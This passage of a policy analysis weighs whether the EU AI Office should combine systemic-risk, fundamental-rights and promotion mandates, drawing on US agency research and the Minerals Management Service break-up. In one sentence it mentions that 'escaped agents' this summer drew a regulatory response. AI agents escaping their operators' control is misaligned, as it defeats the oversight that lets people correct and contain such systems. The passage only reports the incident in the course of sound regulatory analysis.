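Research on other regulators suggests another possible reason for the AI Office's early focus on systemic risk. Agencies with several goals tend to work hardest on the goals whose results are easy to measure or politically rewarding. The research gives less support for splitting such agencies up, and much of it concerns agencies that combine regulation with a different kind of job, such as leasing drilling sites.

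### Why some goals win

The theory comes from economics, where a "principal" hands tasks to an "agent" and rewards the results it can observe. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied it to American federal agencies, with Congress as the principal. Suppose an agency has two tasks, and Congress can easily count the results of one but can hardly judge the other. Managers put more effort into the first because Congress will see the results at the next budget hearing, but may not notice work on the second. They have this incentive even if they care about both goals exactly as Congress does, and even if they are neither lazy nor under an industry's influence.

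When work on one goal makes another easier, both benefit, but agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure and also compete with measurable ones. Congress can give an agency more reason to pursue a goal through hearings, budgets and wider powers. It is presumably more likely to do so after a scandal or under pressure from a well-organised lobby, which would favour urgent goals and those with strong supporters.

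This fits what we know about the AI Office. Its evaluators can report how many attacks on a model succeeded. They could also report how a model scores paired CVs, but not how many applicants missed out on a job because of it. Political attention has also favoured systemic risk, as when Mythos prompted a parliamentary question about staffing. But a regulator with one goal would also have responded to this summer's escaped agents, so the theory is only a partial explanation.

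### Carrigan's test

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested whether regulators that also have other duties perform worse. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded federal programmes, partly by scoring from 0 to 100 whether each had met its goals. Carrigan averaged these scores by agency, covering 1,062 programmes at 144 agencies and giving more weight to programmes with more money. He then grouped the agencies by whether they regulated, did something else, or did both.

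| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory programmes only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that did both scored about nine points lower than the other agencies, which averaged 56.9. The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for funding and for the agencies' political leanings. Controlling for political leanings matters because the Bush administration graded the agencies, and those with a conservative reputation scored higher.

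The combined agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. This doesn't fit the idea that agencies sacrifice one goal to another, though the averages could hide some agencies that neglected regulation and others that neglected their second job. Carrigan also found, in a survey of federal employees, that 29% of those in combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in the other two groups. That confusion explained only part of the performance gap. He suspected that the rest came from the difficulty of coordinating related tasks.

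These are correlations from one country, and an agency may have several jobs because its field is difficult. Structure, politics and funding together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so plenty of agencies with several jobs did well.

### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the US Interior Department created in 1982. It collected the money companies owed for oil and gas from federal land and waters, leased areas of the seabed for drilling, and enforced safety rules on offshore rigs. The department combined these jobs because an earlier agency had neglected revenue collection and had coordinated poorly with a second agency on offshore leasing and safety.

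On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The reasoning was that an agency that both collects revenue from drilling and enforces safety rules will go easy on safety, because strict rules slow drilling down. Inspectors in one Louisiana office had also accepted meals and hunting trips from the companies they oversaw.

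Carrigan thinks the conflict between revenue and safety explains little. The two sides of MMS hardly worked together, and the revenue division was based in Colorado, far from the rigs. They also competed for money. The revenue division's budget grew by almost 50% in real terms between 1983 and 2002, while the safety programme's fell by 24% up to 1997. For most of the agency's history, Congress complained about revenue collection rather than safety, which is the reverse of what the usual account predicts. Part of the trouble was that the offshore division did not pass on production data that the revenue auditors needed. MMS had separated the two jobs to stop them from conflicting, and the separation made it worse at collecting revenue.

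Leasing and safety were in the same division, and the conflict between them looks more real. Between 1996 and 2009 the leasing budget grew faster than the safety budget. But Carrigan attributes the shift mostly to politics. Offshore regulation featured in 21 congressional hearings during the agency's first 13 years, but only one hearing in the next 15 years discussed regulation at any length. Presidents of both parties wanted more drilling, and polls showed the public moving the same way. MMS arguably did what elected officials wanted, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same officials. A separate agency might still have warned Congress more forcefully, and Carrigan's evidence can't rule that out.

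### What the break-up cured

By October 2011, the Interior Department had split revenue, leasing and safety among three bodies. The director of the new safety bureau no longer had to care about selling leases, but this did not make the bureau effective. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the bureau still had not fully fixed weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that dated from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. A year later, GAO called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders.

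The bureau did eventually improve. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, the auditors later judged that it had met all their criteria for restructuring oversight, after more than 180 reforms. This suggests that patient management achieved something the reorganisation had not, although the reforms may have been easier in a bureau with a single purpose.

Some problems still involved both bureaus. Oil companies have to remove old wells and platforms, and many do so late. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, the leasing bureau had worked for more than a decade on proposals to deal with the risks without finishing them. The auditors wanted both bureaus to prioritize their planned actions.

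The department has since undone much of the split. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting the leasing and safety bureaus (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In the order, the department promised better safety, oversight and efficiency. The environmental group NRDC, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, recalled that the commission on the disaster had found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. The administration also wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused it.

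In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan warned against reorganising an agency after a disaster. One secretary ordered the split of MMS and another reversed it, which shows how easily a split inside a department can be undone. The Commission could separate or merge the AI Office's units just as easily.

### Promotion is the closer parallel

The AI Office has at least three goals, because besides dealing with systemic risk and fundamental rights it has to support the development and use of AI in Europe. Most of its units work on this third goal. MMS and the agencies in Carrigan's statistics, which combined regulation with other work, resemble the Office more in this respect than in its pairing of systemic risk with fundamental rights. Carrigan's test didn't examine regulators that protect the public from two kinds of harm.

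Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same target. Mistral, the French model developer, is such a target for the Office, which supervises its models and also wants European AI companies to succeed. Carrigan notes that Japan's nuclear regulator was criticised for a similar conflict after the Fukushima meltdown, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

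The mandates on systemic risk and fundamental rights usually align, since both restrain the provider. Work on one can also help the other, because access to a model allows testing for both. But they compete for staff time, and their aims sometimes conflict. For example, a company that closely monitors its chatbot's users will catch more hackers but also read more private conversations.

The legal definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, so splitting the two between regulators would be awkward. Unless legislators rewrote the definition, both regulators would have to enforce the same article against the same company over the same model. Public land raises a similar problem. Biber writes that it would be "just plain silly" to have one agency for logging, another for mining and a third for grazing, because their projects would collide and they would need a fourth agency to coordinate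 them.

### The case for one regulator

The debate over the Office's design has mostly been about whether it should be independent of the Commission, and less often about whether one office should hold both protective mandates. Some of the arguments apply to both questions.

The best reason to have one regulator is that harm can pass from a model into its uses. Gaia Marcus's comparison of models to car engines supports this, as does the Center for Democracy & Technology's criticism of the Code. Both argued for stronger duties on model providers, but those duties work best if the regulator also learns what happens in the finished products. However, national authorities oversee most hiring and credit tools, so the Office will learn about only some of the harm unless those authorities share what they find.

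The Digital Omnibus gave many companies that build on their own models a single contact. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal as "further centralisation". A single contact spares a company from explaining its model to many national authorities, but it helps applicants only if the Office's units share information.

In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), the Brussels think tank Bruegel argues for keeping technical staff together. It says AI and the law are both still changing quickly, so moving enforcement elsewhere would deprive the Commission of expertise it needs to write the rules. It also cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries, in which larger authorities did better work. A larger staff would help protect rights, though, only if it included people who know about discrimination.

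### The case for independence

Before Parliament had settled its position on the Act, its lead negotiators proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook*. The office would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council. Conservative members had earlier resisted the idea of an agency.

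*The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, supported the plan partly because controlling AI directly is technically demanding. The association had called for a stronger central body in an open letter signed by 60 companies and business associations. The need for specialist knowledge would also favour a separate rights regulator, since Biber notes that a new agency with one core mission can more easily recruit and train a particular profession. But a rights regulator with few technical staff would depend on the Office for access to models and for tests.

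The second argument concerns funding. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, asked early on how large the Office's budget would be and whether it would have political aims. Bruegel points out that two EU financial regulators charge fees to the firms they supervise, which protects their budgets from political cuts. The Commission charges large platforms a fee under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no such fee for model providers. Legislators could add one without creating an agency, although the Commission would still decide how to use the Office's staff.

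Bruegel's main concern is political pressure. The US has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules, and Bruegel also worries that the Commission could punish foreign companies to help European ones. It models the first problem as a simple game in which the EU gains *B* from enforcing its rules and loses a larger amount, *D*, if the US retaliates. If retaliation is certain, the Commission does better by holding back, because enforcement would leave the EU with a net loss of *D − B*. An independent agency would enforce the rules anyway. Bruegel expects that the US would then stop imposing tariffs, since they would achieve nothing and also hurt the US. If the US continued to retaliate, the EU would bear the net loss.

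According to Bruegel, studies find that a regulator's independence either improves regulation or has no effect, and the benefit to competition enforcement disappears when independence exists only on paper. EU case law since 1958 limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, although the courts have relaxed this limit. Bruegel considers this less of an obstacle for the AI Act, which it regards mainly as product regulation. But it counts deciding which models to supervise among the Commission's discretionary powers, and those decisions are central to the Office's work on systemic risk.

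Bruegel recommends an independent agency now for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by 2029 whether an EU agency is needed. Bruegel estimates that setting up an agency for platforms would take three to four years, so one for AI would be unlikely before the 2030s.

Moving both protective mandates to an independent agency and leaving promotion with the Commission would remove the conflict most like the one at MMS. The agency would still have trouble dividing its time between work on hacking and work on discrimination, because its staff would face the same problem Biber describes, that some goals are easier to measure than others.

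### Remedies that don't need a new agency

One of two gentler remedies Biber describes is to make an agency analyse the neglected goal before it acts. Since 1970 American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, and many hired biologists and other specialists to write the studies, who over time could change how their colleagues thought. If the Office had to include a section on fundamental rights in every model evaluation, it would need people who could write one.

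The other option is to let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them. Comments take little effort but are easy to ignore, while a veto is stronger and leads to more disputes and lawsuits. The EU's rights agency can only comment, through its seat on the Advisory Forum. A right to comment on the Office's evaluation plans would give the agency more influence without making it a second regulator.

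The European Data Protection Supervisor also has to balance two roles, privacy and AI supervision. In March 2026 it told members of Parliament that it was considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between the two roles, with safeguards for confidentiality and for the independence of each (EDPS 2026). The Commission could write similar rules for its Regulation and Compliance unit and its AI Safety unit, for example by requiring each to tell the other when it opens a case about a company they both oversee.
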